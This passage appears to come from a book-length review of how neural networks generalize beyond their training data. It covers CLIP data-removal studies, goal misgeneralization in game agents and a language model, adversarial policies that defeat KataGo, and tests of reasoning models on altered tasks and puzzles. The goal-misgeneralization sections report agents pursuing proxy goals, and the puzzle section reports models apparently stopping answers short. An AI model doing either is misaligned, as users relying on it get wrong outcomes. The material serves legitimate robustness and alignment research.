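Sketches are rare in ImageNet but common on the internet, so CLIP might do well on sketches because it trained on them. Radford and colleagues found early evidence for this when they tested CLIP on handwritten digits, since its training data contained almost no similar images. CLIP classified only 88% of the digits correctly, worse than a simple linear classifier trained on the raw pixels. They wrote that CLIP "does little to address the underlying problem of brittle generalization" and instead relies on training data so varied that nothing is unfamiliar.

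In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) tested whether CLIP generalizes well because its training data contains near-duplicates of test images. About 3% of the images in a standard sketch test had near-duplicates in LAION, a public collection of image-text pairs from the web. A CLIP model was right about 69% of the time on sketches with near-duplicates in its training data, and 35% of the time on those with nothing similar.

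They then combined LAION with ImageNet and removed every image that was more similar to a test sketch than the closest ImageNet image was, which eliminated 8.3 million of 201 million images. After retraining, CLIP's accuracy on sketches fell from 50.2% to 44.8%. An ImageNet network with the same ordinary accuracy would be expected to score about 14%. CLIP therefore kept about 30 points of effective robustness, so near-duplicates could not explain most of its advantage.

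However, removing the sketches most like a test sketch of a dog still left millions of other drawings from which a model could learn how drawings depict things. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, therefore removed the whole style. They labelled thousands of images by hand and trained a classifier to separate natural images, mostly photographs, from renditions, such as sketches, paintings and clip art. They kept only the images that the classifier labelled with high confidence, leaving 57 million natural images and 16 million renditions. They also removed misplaced images from the tests.

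| 57 million training images | Accuracy on natural images | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |
| 44 million natural, 13 million renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |

CLIP lost more than half of its accuracy on renditions when it was trained without them. The proportion lost was similar for training sets of 4 million to 57 million images, so there was no sign that more photographs alone would solve the problem. The true loss may be slightly larger, because the classifier that selected the natural images was tuned to be correct on 98% of those it accepted, so the training set probably still contained some drawings.

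CLIP kept its advantage on shifted photographs when Mayilvahanan and colleagues removed drawings from its training data. The model trained only on natural images was as far above the ImageNet trend on these photographs as models trained on all of LAION. But they did not remove photographs with odd viewpoints or backgrounds. The result shows that CLIP does not need drawings to handle such photographs, but not how it would do if every odd viewpoint were missing from its training data.

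### What each side can conclude

The removal experiments support the view that brittleness comes largely from the training data. Replacing less than a quarter of the training images more than doubled accuracy on renditions and lowered accuracy on natural images by less than one point. No special training method in DomainBed had produced a comparable gain, although DomainBed used different tests. Models trained on more photographs also needed far fewer renditions to reach the same accuracy on renditions.

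The same experiments are evidence against the stronger claim that web-scale training teaches a network to handle any new kind of image. Most of the gain on renditions came from having seen renditions in training. Mayilvahanan and colleagues said such training "merely creates the illusion" of out-of-distribution generalization, which is a slight overstatement, since 17.8% accuracy is well above guessing on tests with many categories.

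A later paper, *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025), controlled which styles and objects appeared in training. Models needed a variety of styles in training to recognise objects in a completely new style, and also to recognise a familiar object in a familiar style when the two had never appeared together. They sometimes did worse on these new combinations than on an entirely new style.

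More training data is a practical remedy when the likely distribution shift is known and examples of it exist. It helps less with sensors or attacks that do not exist yet. Researchers have had much the same debate about language models.

### Are networks extrapolating all the time?

In *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) disputed the claim, often made by critics, that neural networks can interpolate between training examples but fail when they have to extrapolate. They used a standard geometric definition based on the *convex hull* of a dataset, which is the set of all weighted averages of its points, with nonnegative weights that add up to 1. For three points in a plane, the hull is the triangle with those points as its corners. Under this definition, a model interpolates when a new input lies inside the hull and extrapolates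 when it lies outside.

When inputs have many features, almost every new input falls outside the convex hull of the training data, because a value beyond the training range on a single feature is enough to put it there. Given 999 training examples, a new example from the same source has a 2 in 1,000 chance of being the highest or lowest on any one feature. If an input has 3,072 independent features, the number of values in a small colour image, it has a 99.8% chance of being the highest or lowest on at least one. Real pixels are not independent, but the hull also excludes many inputs whose values are all within the training range but combined in unusual ways.

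Balestriero and colleagues cite a theorem for points spread evenly through a d-dimensional ball. As d grows, a new point is almost certain to be outside the convex hull of the training data unless the number of training points exceeds about 2^(d/2)/d, which is 11 trillion for 100 dimensions. In real images, they found that the share of test images inside the hull fell exponentially as they considered more pixels. The share also fell as they considered more of the features a trained network computes, from 90% of ImageNet test images with 10 randomly chosen features to 1% with 30.

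Since networks do well on these ordinary test images, being outside the hull cannot by itself explain why they fail. In Marcus's copying experiment, for example, every ten-digit binary number is a corner of a ten-dimensional cube, and no corner is an average of other corners. Any number held back from training is therefore outside the hull, whether it is even or odd, but only the odd numbers require the network to copy a 1 in the last position, where every training example had a 0.

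This argument does not show that networks handle distribution shift well. *Over-parameterization* (2022) also concludes that image classifiers extrapolate, but describes this extrapolation as "significant yet limited". A photograph just outside the convex hull of similar photographs is very different from the input x = 10 given to a network trained on x between −1 and 1. A useful explanation must include how far an input is from the training data, which features differ, and whether the network learned a rule that still holds there.

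### Newer tests of image models

Snow, blur and noise also became common in training data once developers collected images from the web. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses six artificial distortions that are unlikely to appear in such data. One of them rebuilds a picture from tiles that each contain another picture. The researchers tested 58 vision models, the general-purpose models GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and 19 people, who saw each picture briefly and chose among 16 categories.

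The best models matched or beat the best people overall. These models were far ahead when stickers or shapes covered the object, but people did better on the strongest version of a distortion that replaces the image with bent vertical lines. Earlier networks did much worse than people on distorted pictures, so these results are evidence of progress on unfamiliar images.

The out-of-distribution gap was still large. One leading model classified 99.8% of the undistorted images correctly but averaged 57% over the six distortions. After training on examples of these distortions, it averaged 88%, so the distorted images had contained much of the information it needed.

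*OODBench* used yes-or-no questions to test ten vision-language models on common objects that were inconspicuous or had an unusual form. The models did notably worse than on typical images. To find difficult cases, the researchers used models trained similarly to CLIP and selected objects that these models matched poorly with their names. This selection would probably lower scores even if the images were not rare in training, so the drop partly reflects difficulty.

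Newer models have improved on some known weaknesses. In *Blind-Spots-Bench* (2026), three scores rose from 35 to 66, 60 to 82, and 60 to 84 between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The same scores rose by only 2 to 6 points between GPT-5 and GPT-5.2. Outsiders cannot repeat the removal experiments on these models because the developers have not released the training data.

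## 2018–2025: game-playing agents in altered and adversarial games

Unlike an image classifier, an agent that makes a mistake keeps acting on it. Games are convenient for studying this because researchers can change one feature of a game and watch what a trained agent does next.

Most of these agents are trained by reinforcement learning. The network gives each possible action a probability, plays the game, and compares the reward it receives with the reward it predicted. If it predicts 0.3 at the start of an attempt and receives 1, the surplus of 0.7 makes the actions it took more probable. If it receives nothing, the shortfall of 0.3 makes them less probable. The update does not depend on why the actions worked, so if two goals would lead to the same actions in every training game, the rewards cannot favour one over the other.

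### How many levels an agent needs

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the far left of a level and has to reach a single coin at the far right. Touching an obstacle or a monster ends the attempt, and only the coin gives a reward. A program generates the levels, so researchers can make as many as they like.

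At the time, researchers commonly trained and tested agents on the same levels. Cobbe and colleagues trained agents with a small network and a deeper one, then tested them on levels they had not trained on.

| Training levels | Small network: solved in training / new levels solved | Deeper network: solved in training / new levels solved |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99% / 67% | 99% / 67% |
| 500 | 98% / 71% | 99% / 80% |
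| 4,000 | 90% / 78% | 98% / 96% |
| 16,000 | 89% / 88% | 98% / 98% |
| Unlimited | 91% / 90% | 98% / 98% |

An agent trained on 100 levels could do almost perfectly on them and still fail a third of new ones. Training on enough levels closed the gap, and the deeper network needed fewer of them. In a maze game, agents trained on 16,000 mazes solved 99% of those but only 87% of new ones. Replacing some of the agent's actions with random ones during training also helped, and it helped more than several standard remedies for memorisation. One likely reason is that random actions put the agent in situations it would otherwise have avoided.

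The new levels came from the same generator as the training levels, and all of them had the coin at the far right, so they tested for memorisation but not distribution shift.

### Moving the coin

Koch, Langosco and colleagues moved the coin in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), the first version of the paper later renamed *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, which the first section introduced. They trained an agent on 100,000 ordinary levels, enough to rule out memorisation as the main problem, and then tested it on levels with the coin in a random but reachable place. The agent still jumped over obstacles and avoided monsters, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level, collecting the coin only when it was in the way.

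Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the *CoinRun* experiment on 50,000 test levels. Their agent got the coin in 59.1% of them, and a crude program that only moved right, with some jumping, got it in 55.5%. The trained agent was also better at avoiding obstacles, which could explain the 3.6-point difference, so its score doesn't show that it was even partly pursuing the coin. In one level it kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it.

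Such behaviour is *goal misgeneralization*: the agent keeps its skills after the shift but uses them to pursue a goal other than the intended one. "Goal" here describes what the agent does and does not imply that the network contains a stated aim. A later experiment by Koch and colleagues shows why this caution is needed. Their network had one output that chose actions and another that estimated future reward. The reward estimate was highest just before the end wall, and the coin had no discernible effect on it. When the researchers made the wall passable, the agent went straight through it all 114 times it got there, moving away from the place with the highest estimated reward. The action output had learned something like "move right" and the reward output something like "reach the wall", rather than the intended "get the coin".

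The failure also occurs when position is not a clue. An agent trained to find a yellow gem in a maze later had to choose between a yellow star and a red gem. It went to the star, except when it got stuck in a corner. Another agent earned rewards for opening chests, each of which required a key. Chests outnumbered keys two to one in training, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When keys outnumbered chests, the agent still took detours to collect every key before opening the last chest.

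### Was there a right answer?

If the coin is always at the end of the level, "get the coin" and "reach the end" fit the training rewards equally well, and only people's own expectations favour the coin. One can therefore argue that these agents did nothing wrong. This is a good defence of the learning algorithm, but it does not help anyone who has to rely on the agent. Koch and colleagues accept that the rewards did not identify the goal, and regard this as the reason the problem is hard. The stars and moons in the first section present the same difficulty.

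A person can sometimes supply the missing information. Armstrong and colleagues let an agent explore 50 levels where the coin had been moved, without giving it rewards. Their algorithm then produced two candidate goals, which corresponded to the coin and the right-hand end of the level, and a person could choose between them by looking at two pictures. After further practice on the chosen goal, the agent got the coin in 71.7% of levels. An agent that pursued both goals, with no human choice, got it in 65.4%. The improvement required only one human decision, but the algorithm is proprietary, and 71.7% is well below the success rates on ordinary levels.

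In other cases, the agent did have evidence about the right goal. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) studied an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in the right order. In training, it could follow a partner that knew the order. When the researchers gave it a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order, it followed that partner too, although its input included the penalty for each mistake. It did far worse than an agent moving at random. When the researchers turned its view upside down instead, it got stuck and was penalised much less. This supports the argument in the first section that a wrong goal can do more harm than incompetence.

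Shah and colleagues also found goal misgeneralization in a language model that had not been trained on the task by reinforcement learning. They showed the model ten worked examples of arithmetic, each with exactly two unknown quantities that it had to ask about. When given 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it asked, "What's 6?" They acknowledge that they designed many of their cases to produce such failures, so the cases show that goal misgeneralization can happen but provide little evidence of how often it does.

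### A few informative levels

More varied training removes many of these failures. Koch and colleagues trained additional agents with the coin placed randomly 1, 2, 5 or 10% of the time. At 2%, the agents ran past the coin to the end of the level only about a third as often as before. Shah and colleagues also found that varying the coin's position in training prevented the failure. A few examples can be enough if they distinguish the intended goal from the alternative.

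They are not always enough, and Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) explained why in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. Suppose a mouse gets a score between 0 and 1 for finding cheese in a maze, and the cheese is in the top-left corner in 99% of training mazes. A mouse that always runs to the corner loses at most 1 point in each of the other mazes, so its average score is within 0.01 of the best possible. Training that stops within 0.01 of the best average may therefore produce this mouse. If the cheese is elsewhere in 95% of the mazes it meets after training, and it loses 0.8 points in each of those by ignoring the cheese, its average loss is 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76.

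Abdel Sadek and colleagues studied an alternative that uses *regret*, the best possible score in a maze minus the agent's score. A second program searches for mazes in which the agent's regret is high, and the agent trains on those. The mouse that runs to the corner has high regret when the cheese is elsewhere, so such mazes stop being rare in training. The researchers proved that if training gets within 0.01 of the lowest achievable worst-case regret, the agent's average loss is at most 0.01 on any mix of the available mazes. In their experiments, existing regret-based methods were more robust than ordinary training but still failed in some cases, because they only approximately minimize worst-case regret.

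The proof assumes that the second program can generate mazes that expose any wrong goal the agent might learn, and that the reward is correct in those mazes. Nobody has to know the wrong goal in advance, but outside games it is hard to ensure that the range of possible training situations includes ones that expose it. Shah and colleagues describe a hypothetical scheduling assistant, trained before the COVID-19 pandemic, that learns to book restaurants because its user always met friends there. Its developers would have had little reason to include a pandemic in its training.

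### A weak player that beats a superhuman one

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, changed only the opponent, whereas the coin experiments changed the game itself. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board to surround territory and capture each other's stones. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time, learned by playing against itself. Its network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search program uses the network to examine possible continuations before each move.

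Wang and colleagues trained an attacking program against a fixed copy of KataGo. The attacker could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see its weights, and in a game it could only make legal moves. Its training took about 14% as much computation as KataGo's.

| Positions KataGo examined per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|
| None (network alone) | 100% |
| 4,096 | 97% |
| 1 million | 82% |
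| 10 million | 72% |

When it examines 4,096 positions per move, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. Examining 10 million positions takes over an hour per move on a powerful home computer. The last two rates come from only 50 games each, but they clearly show that more search reduced the problem without removing it. The search uses the same network to judge the positions it reaches, so the network's mistakes can also affect the search.

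The attacker was a poor Go player that lost to human amateurs, but it beat KataGo by steering games towards large ring-shaped groups of stones, whose safety KataGo misevaluated. For most of such a game, KataGo estimated its own chance of winning at above 99%, and it often changed the estimate only one move before losing the group, so the estimate gave no useful warning.

Self-play can make an agent very strong and still leave a weakness like this. Suppose a kind of position causes KataGo to lose, but arises in only one of every 100,000 games between copies of itself. Correcting the mistake would raise its average win rate by at most 0.001 percentage points, so training would do very little to correct it. An opponent that can bring about the position in every game would win every game. Improving average play and removing the worst failures are therefore partly separate tasks, even in a game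 where every opponent is trying to win.

A Go expert on the team learned the strategy from the attacker's games and, without help from a computer, won more than 90% of games against a highly ranked KataGo bot on a public server. Similar strategies have since worked against several other leading programs, which shows that an attack prepared on one system can work on another, as with adversarial images.

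### Three defences

An earlier attack had tricked KataGo into ending games too soon, and Wang and colleagues blocked it by adding one fixed rule. The attack using ring-shaped groups was harder to defend against. In December 2022, KataGo's developer began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions with such groups. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 50 games against the updated network, even when KataGo examined only 32 positions per move. After the attacker was trained further, it won 47% of games against the same network at 4,096 positions per move.

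Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this defence and two others. In one, they alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo to beat it. In the other, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a transformer, to test whether the weakness came from the way convolutional networks process the board, which is by combining information from small neighbourhoods.

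| Defence | Positions examined per move | New attacker's win rate | Attacker's training computation, as a share of the defender's |
|---|---|---|---|
| A year of training on the weak positions | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| The same, after 1.4 years | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| The same | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Transformer | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The 91% came from a new kind of attack, in which KataGo needlessly gave away two stones. The other attacks in the table were all variations on the ring. People can hardly tell some of these variations apart and find them equally easy to answer, but what KataGo learned from one did not reliably help it against the next. The transformer failed too, which suggests that convolutional networks are not the cause of the weakness. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, since an opponent that reasons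 the same way gives a program little reason to explore such positions. The transformer's high figure in the last column is mainly due to how little training it had.

The defences did make attacks harder. After the nine rounds, one new attacker that won 81% of games at 512 positions per move won only 4% at 4,096. The training also weakened the defended network, which lost 66% of its games against the original KataGo.

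Defending against a known attack took little computation, so training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually work. The obstacle is finding these attacks, which took 18 times as much computation as defending against them in the nine-round experiment. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a faster method that needs no trained attacker and instead searches for game situations in which an agent fails. Tseng and colleagues also suggest training with a varied population of opponents, or letting the defender keep learning while under attack.

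### Do people have blind spots too?

Human players also have weaknesses, so it may be unfair to expect a program to have none. Tseng and colleagues therefore proposed a lower standard. A program is *human-robust* if a person of ordinary skill, without hindsight, could never consistently and deliberately do substantially better than the program, even if an observer who knows everything about the game chose which decisions to hand to that person. The standard allows a program to lose to a stronger player and to make mistakes that people would also make.

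None of the defended programs met this standard. An amateur can answer these attacks correctly almost every time, usually by making an obvious capture or by not giving stones away. KataGo's failures are therefore not explained only by Go being too complex for anyone to master.

The comparison is still unequal in one way, because nobody can train an attacker on millions of games against an unchanging copy of a human champion, and so nobody knows what such an attacker would find. But a champion who kept losing to the same trick would soon change strategy, while a program with fixed weights will keep making the same mistake, as will every other copy of it.

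## 2022–2026: language models on unfamiliar reasoning problems

A Go program trains only on Go, so researchers can find out whether a kind of position was rare in its training games. But a language model trains on much of the internet, so when it solves a problem, outsiders usually cannot tell whether it worked out the answer or adapted one from its training data.

In 2022, Wei and colleagues found that language models solve more problems if they write out intermediate steps, called a *chain of thought*, before answering. From 2024, developers used reinforcement learning to train *reasoning models*, which write long chains of thought by default. This text often reads like careful reasoning, but a network trained on many written solutions might produce it by imitating them.

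### Familiar tasks with altered rules

In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), Wu and colleagues tried to tell reasoning from recall by changing rules that are almost always the same in the training data. They did this for 11 tasks. For example, they asked models to add two-digit numbers in base 9, where a column carries when it reaches 9 instead of 10. To add 27 and 62, the right-hand column gives 7 + 2 = 9, so one writes 0 and carries 1. The left-hand column gives 2 + 6 + 1 = 9, which carries again, so the answer is 100. A model that falls back on ordinary arithmetic will answer 89. Other tasks swapped the knights and bishops in chess or numbered the items of a Python list from 1 instead of 0.

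GPT-4 and the other models did substantially worse on the altered tasks, with or without a chain of thought. The researchers also asked simpler questions to check that the models had understood the new rule. GPT-4 usually answered these correctly, so misunderstanding the rule cannot explain most of its errors. But the models scored above chance on most of the altered tasks, so they were not simply reciting, and some of what they had learned about the usual version carried over.

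People would also make more mistakes in base 9 than in base 10, but someone who understands carrying can work out the sum on paper. A chain of thought lets a model write out its steps in a similar way, yet models tested in 2023 were still less accurate in base 9 than in base 10 when they used one.

A milder test keeps the rules and changes only details such as names and numbers. GSM8K, a standard set of grade-school math word problems, was available on the web, so models might have trained on its answers. For *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues at Apple turned 100 of these problems into templates and generated 50 new versions of each. Most models did worse on the new versions than on the originals, and changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. GPT-4o, one of the strongest models at the time, dropped by less than a percentage point on average.

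A second test added a clause that sounded relevant but did not affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. Some models subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. School problems rarely contain useless numbers, so using every number is a shortcut that usually works. Accuracy fell by as much as 65% for the worst-affected model and by 17.5% for o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model. The models were clearly brittle, but the difference between them was early evidence that the brittleness could be reduced.

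### Puzzles of increasing size

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, another study from Apple, tested reasoning models on puzzles. They distrusted the usual mathematics tests, partly because models scored lower on the 2025 edition of an American school competition than on the 2024 edition, while people scored higher. The models may have trained on the 2024 problems.

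All four puzzles can be made larger without changing their rules. In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is present. The other two puzzles involve swapping rows of checkers and rearranging stacks of blocks. A simulator checked every move.

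The main comparisons were between Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its reasoning mode, and between DeepSeek's reasoning model, R1, and its ordinary model, V3. Each model made 25 attempts at each puzzle size and could write up to 64,000 *tokens*, the words and word fragments a language model produces one at a time.

The ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better on small puzzles. The reasoning models did better on medium ones, and the accuracy of both fell to zero on large ones. As the puzzles grew, the reasoning models at first wrote longer chains of thought. Near the point where their accuracy collapsed, they began to write shorter ones, although most were far below the length limit.

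Shojaee and colleagues also put a correct solution method in the prompt for two of the puzzles, so the model only had to follow it, but accuracy did not improve. Following a known method should be much easier than finding one, so this result is harder to dismiss than the collapse in accuracy.

Longer solutions did not always lead to more failures. Claude was nearly perfect at the Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves, but failed River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11. On the Tower of Hanoi with ten disks, it made more than 100 correct moves before its first error, but with twelve disks it made fewer than 50.

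### How much did the test itself cause?

Within days, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written largely by the language model Claude Opus, attributed the collapse mainly to the design of the test. It correctly objected that the study included River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three people, which have no solution, and counted every answer to them as a failure. However, this cannot explain why Claude failed the puzzle with three pairs, which has a solution.

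Lawsen also argued that the larger Hanoi puzzles required too much text. At about 10 tokens per move, a list of moves for 13 disks would exceed the 64,000-token limit. But Lawsen acknowledged that most models' accuracy collapsed before nine disks, a size that needs only about 5,000 tokens. Lawsen suggested that models were cutting their answers short, and quoted one output that described the pattern and then stopped "to avoid making this too long".

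Another possible explanation is that small slips add up. If each move is right with probability p, and slips are independent, the chance of getting all T moves right is p^T. According to Marcus's essay on the Apple study, *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?*, Claude's accuracy is below 80% with seven disks and close to zero with eight. Starting from 80% with seven disks, we can calculate the accuracy that a constant slip rate would give with eight.

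| Disks | Moves | Tokens for the list | Predicted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 95% |
| 7 | 127 | 1,270 | 80% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 64% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 17% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 0.1% |

If the models made errors at a constant rate per move, their accuracy would decline gradually and still be 64% at eight disks, but it was almost zero. So either they made more errors per move on larger puzzles, or they stopped trying to write out the full solution. The shorter chains of thought are consistent with the second explanation but do not rule out the first.

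Lawsen then asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks. They succeeded in nearly every trial, though there were few. The models could therefore produce the method, but failed when they had to carry it out move by move over hundreds of moves.

But this program is a standard textbook exercise, so writing it is weak evidence that a model can reason about new problems. This also weakens the claim that the puzzle was outside the training distribution, because although long lists of moves may be rare on the web, the puzzle and its solution are not. The Apple study therefore showed that reasoning models of early 2025 were unreliable at long, exact procedures, but it provided much less evidence about how they handle unfamiliar problems.

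### Models trained on known data

Testing directly whether a language model can solve unfamiliar problems requires knowing what it was trained on. In the Arizona State University study *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained language models from scratch to apply two operations to strings of letters. "Rotate" replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, so ABCD becomes NOPQ. "Shift" moves the first letter to the end, so ABCD becomes BCDA. Each problem applied two operations in a row, and the model had to write the intermediate string and then the answer.

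The models got 100% of new problems completely right when the problems used combinations of operations from training. They got 0.01% right when the combination was new, even though they had practised both of its operations, and none right when an operation was missing from training altogether.

| Combinations in training | Combination in the test | Reasoning right | Answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
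| Rotate–rotate, rotate–shift, shift–rotate | Shift–shift | 100% | 0.01% |
| Rotate–shift, shift–rotate, shift–shift | Rotate–rotate | 100% | 0.01% |
| Rotate–shift | Shift–rotate | 0% | 100% |
| Shift–rotate | Rotate–shift | 0% | 100% |

In the first two rows, the models wrote the right steps but got the wrong answer. In the last two, they wrote the wrong steps but still got the right answer, which was possible because the order of the two operations does not affect the result. ABCD becomes OPQN whether it is rotated or shifted first. Whether the steps in a chain of thought are right can therefore be a poor guide to whether the answer is right.

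After training on four-letter strings, the models also failed on strings that differed only in length, with three or five letters. They tended to add or drop letters to make four. Inserting a single meaningless token into a problem also reduced accuracy.

The models had failed on new combinations, but they learned them quickly when about 0.015% of the examples in a further round of training showed the missing combination. That would be about 69 examples if the round covered all 456,976 four-letter strings.

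Zhao and colleagues supported their account with a theorem. For an error rate between 0 and 1, and leaving out a term for sampling error, it states that

test error ≤ training error + 2Δ.

Here Δ is the largest difference between the probabilities that the training and test distributions assign to the same set of cases. If shift–shift never occurs in training and the test contains nothing else, Δ is 1 and the theorem only guarantees that the error is at most 200%, which is true of any model. The theorem would therefore hold whether the model failed or succeeded on new combinations, so the evidence for the account comes from the experiments.

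Zhao and colleagues also trained larger models from scratch, with up to 3 billion weights, and found the same pattern at every size. They saw similar trends when they gave two existing language models, with 8 and 14 billion weights, further training on their letter problems, so increasing size alone does not solve the problem.

The study's models also differ from large language models in their training data, not only in size. The two operations combine in only four ways, and the study's models trained on at most three of them, which is little evidence that the operations combine freely. Lake and Baroni's 2023 network learned to combine new words because it trained on thousands of tasks that required this, and large language models train on text in which people constantly recombine ideas. Further training on a narrow task can also remove flexibility that a model already had, as it did when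 researchers fitted CLIP to ImageNet. The study shows that writing out steps does not by itself let a network handle new combinations, but it does not show how much broader training would help.

### Marcus's reading

Marcus saw both studies as confirming the 1998 argument that networks generalise within their training distribution and tend to break down outside it. The Apple paper, Marcus said, "echoes and amplifies" that argument. Marcus told Hoffmann in *'Not on the Best Path'* that this happens because approximating a function is different from learning it. A network can match the function's values near its training examples without learning the rule behind them. To address this, Marcus prefers combining networks with the explicit rules of older AI programs.

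Marcus makes the boldest version of the claim in *This one important fact about current AI explains almost everything*, arguing that generative AI techniques will fail when a case is far enough from the training examples. One example is a car crash involving an overturned double trailer. A person would see something big blocking the road, but a driving system trained without such pictures might not recognise it as an obstacle.

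The two studies of 2025 support this claim less well than Marcus suggested. The shift–shift problems are inside the training space as Marcus defined it, because shift had appeared in training as both the first and the second operation, and his 1998 argument left open whether networks could handle such combinations. The operation missing from training altogether is outside the space, but a model trained from scratch has no information about what that operation should do, so we can learn little from its failure there. Marcus pointed out that programs for solving the Tower of Hanoi are freely available on the web, so unfamiliarity is a poor explanation for the failures on that puzzle.

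Marcus also acknowledged that many people fail with eight disks, but argued that AI should combine human adaptability with the reliability of computers. That is a sensible standard for a system people will depend on, but it is about how reliably a model carries out a known procedure. The 1998 claim was about what a model can learn from limited examples.

Because the models failed at the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle that a program had solved in 1957, Marcus predicted that models like Claude and o3 had only a remote chance of leading to artificial general intelligence. His prediction assumes that a system that fails at a task that is easy for computers will also fail at tasks that are hard for people. That assumption turned out to be wrong for mathematics in 2026.

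### Proofs that did not exist before

In August 2026, OpenAI's Astra model solved ten major open problems in mathematics. OpenAI said the tokens needed to find the solutions would have cost about $2,000 (Mowshowitz, *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*). In October, the company released solutions or partial results for 372 of about 4,000 open problems. One of these results was a proof that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8. The zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced, and mathematicians had previously ruled them out only in a narrowing sliver of the region where they might lie.

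The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, is the much stronger statement that all these zeros have real part exactly 1/2. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's Claude models. It is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check.

The checks left very little room for error. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) explains that the formal statement comes from Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics, and that experts had already examined it. Dozens of people compiled the code. Two independent tools confirmed that its theorem was exactly Mathlib's statement, and several checking programs in different programming languages accepted the proof. Two of those programs come with formal proofs, based on set theory, that they cannot accept a false result. In a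 separate check, described in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Rubinstein ran all 175,187 files through Lean's own checker and used a second program to check the roughly 1.5 million definitions and results that the proof relies on. Neither checker found an error.

The Riemann proof was one of many recent successes. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted 32 of the top 100 as resolved in the previous six months. That is more than in the years from 1992 to 2025 combined, and the previous record for a single year was four.

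The proofs refute the claim that language models produce nothing new, since the training data could not have contained a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which nobody had found. Bender, Gebru and colleagues called such models "stochastic parrots" in 2021, and Aaronson (2026) used the phrase ironically in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*.

There is some evidence that the models recombined known ideas. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports the number theorist Filippo Nuccio's observation that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. The October paper on the zeta function described its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. Human mathematicians also build on existing methods, and if recombination can settle a problem that had been open for 167 years, the models' reliance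 on it no longer shows what they cannot do.

People had named the Riemann hypothesis for decades as a test of advanced AI, which makes it the best reply to another objection, that the models may have solved whichever famous problems happened to suit them. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a comment making this point by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of AI. The models' success also went beyond finding counterexamples. Among the 300 most-mentioned problems, djbinder found that counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

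Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but stressed that Alpöge, an exceptionally talented mathematician, had guided the models for months. Marcus thought the AI of the time could not have done it alone. This qualification is important for the Riemann hypothesis result, but it does not apply to most of OpenAI's October results, which needed only a single prompt.

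### What exact checking adds

The proofs come from search combined with an exact check, so they don't show that a model's first answer is dependable. Suppose a model finds a valid proof in 1% of its attempts. The chance that at least one of 500 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or 99.3%, and a checker that makes no mistakes will discard the failures. But a user who accepts a single unchecked answer will get a wrong one 99% of the time.

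Checking also stops mistakes from accumulating over a long task. If each line of a 17-million-line proof had a 99.9% chance of being right, a first draft would contain about 17,000 wrong lines. A proof checker can locate them, and the model can rewrite them until none are left. In the Hanoi tests, the simulator scored the list of moves only after the model had finished, so a single wrong move failed the whole attempt.

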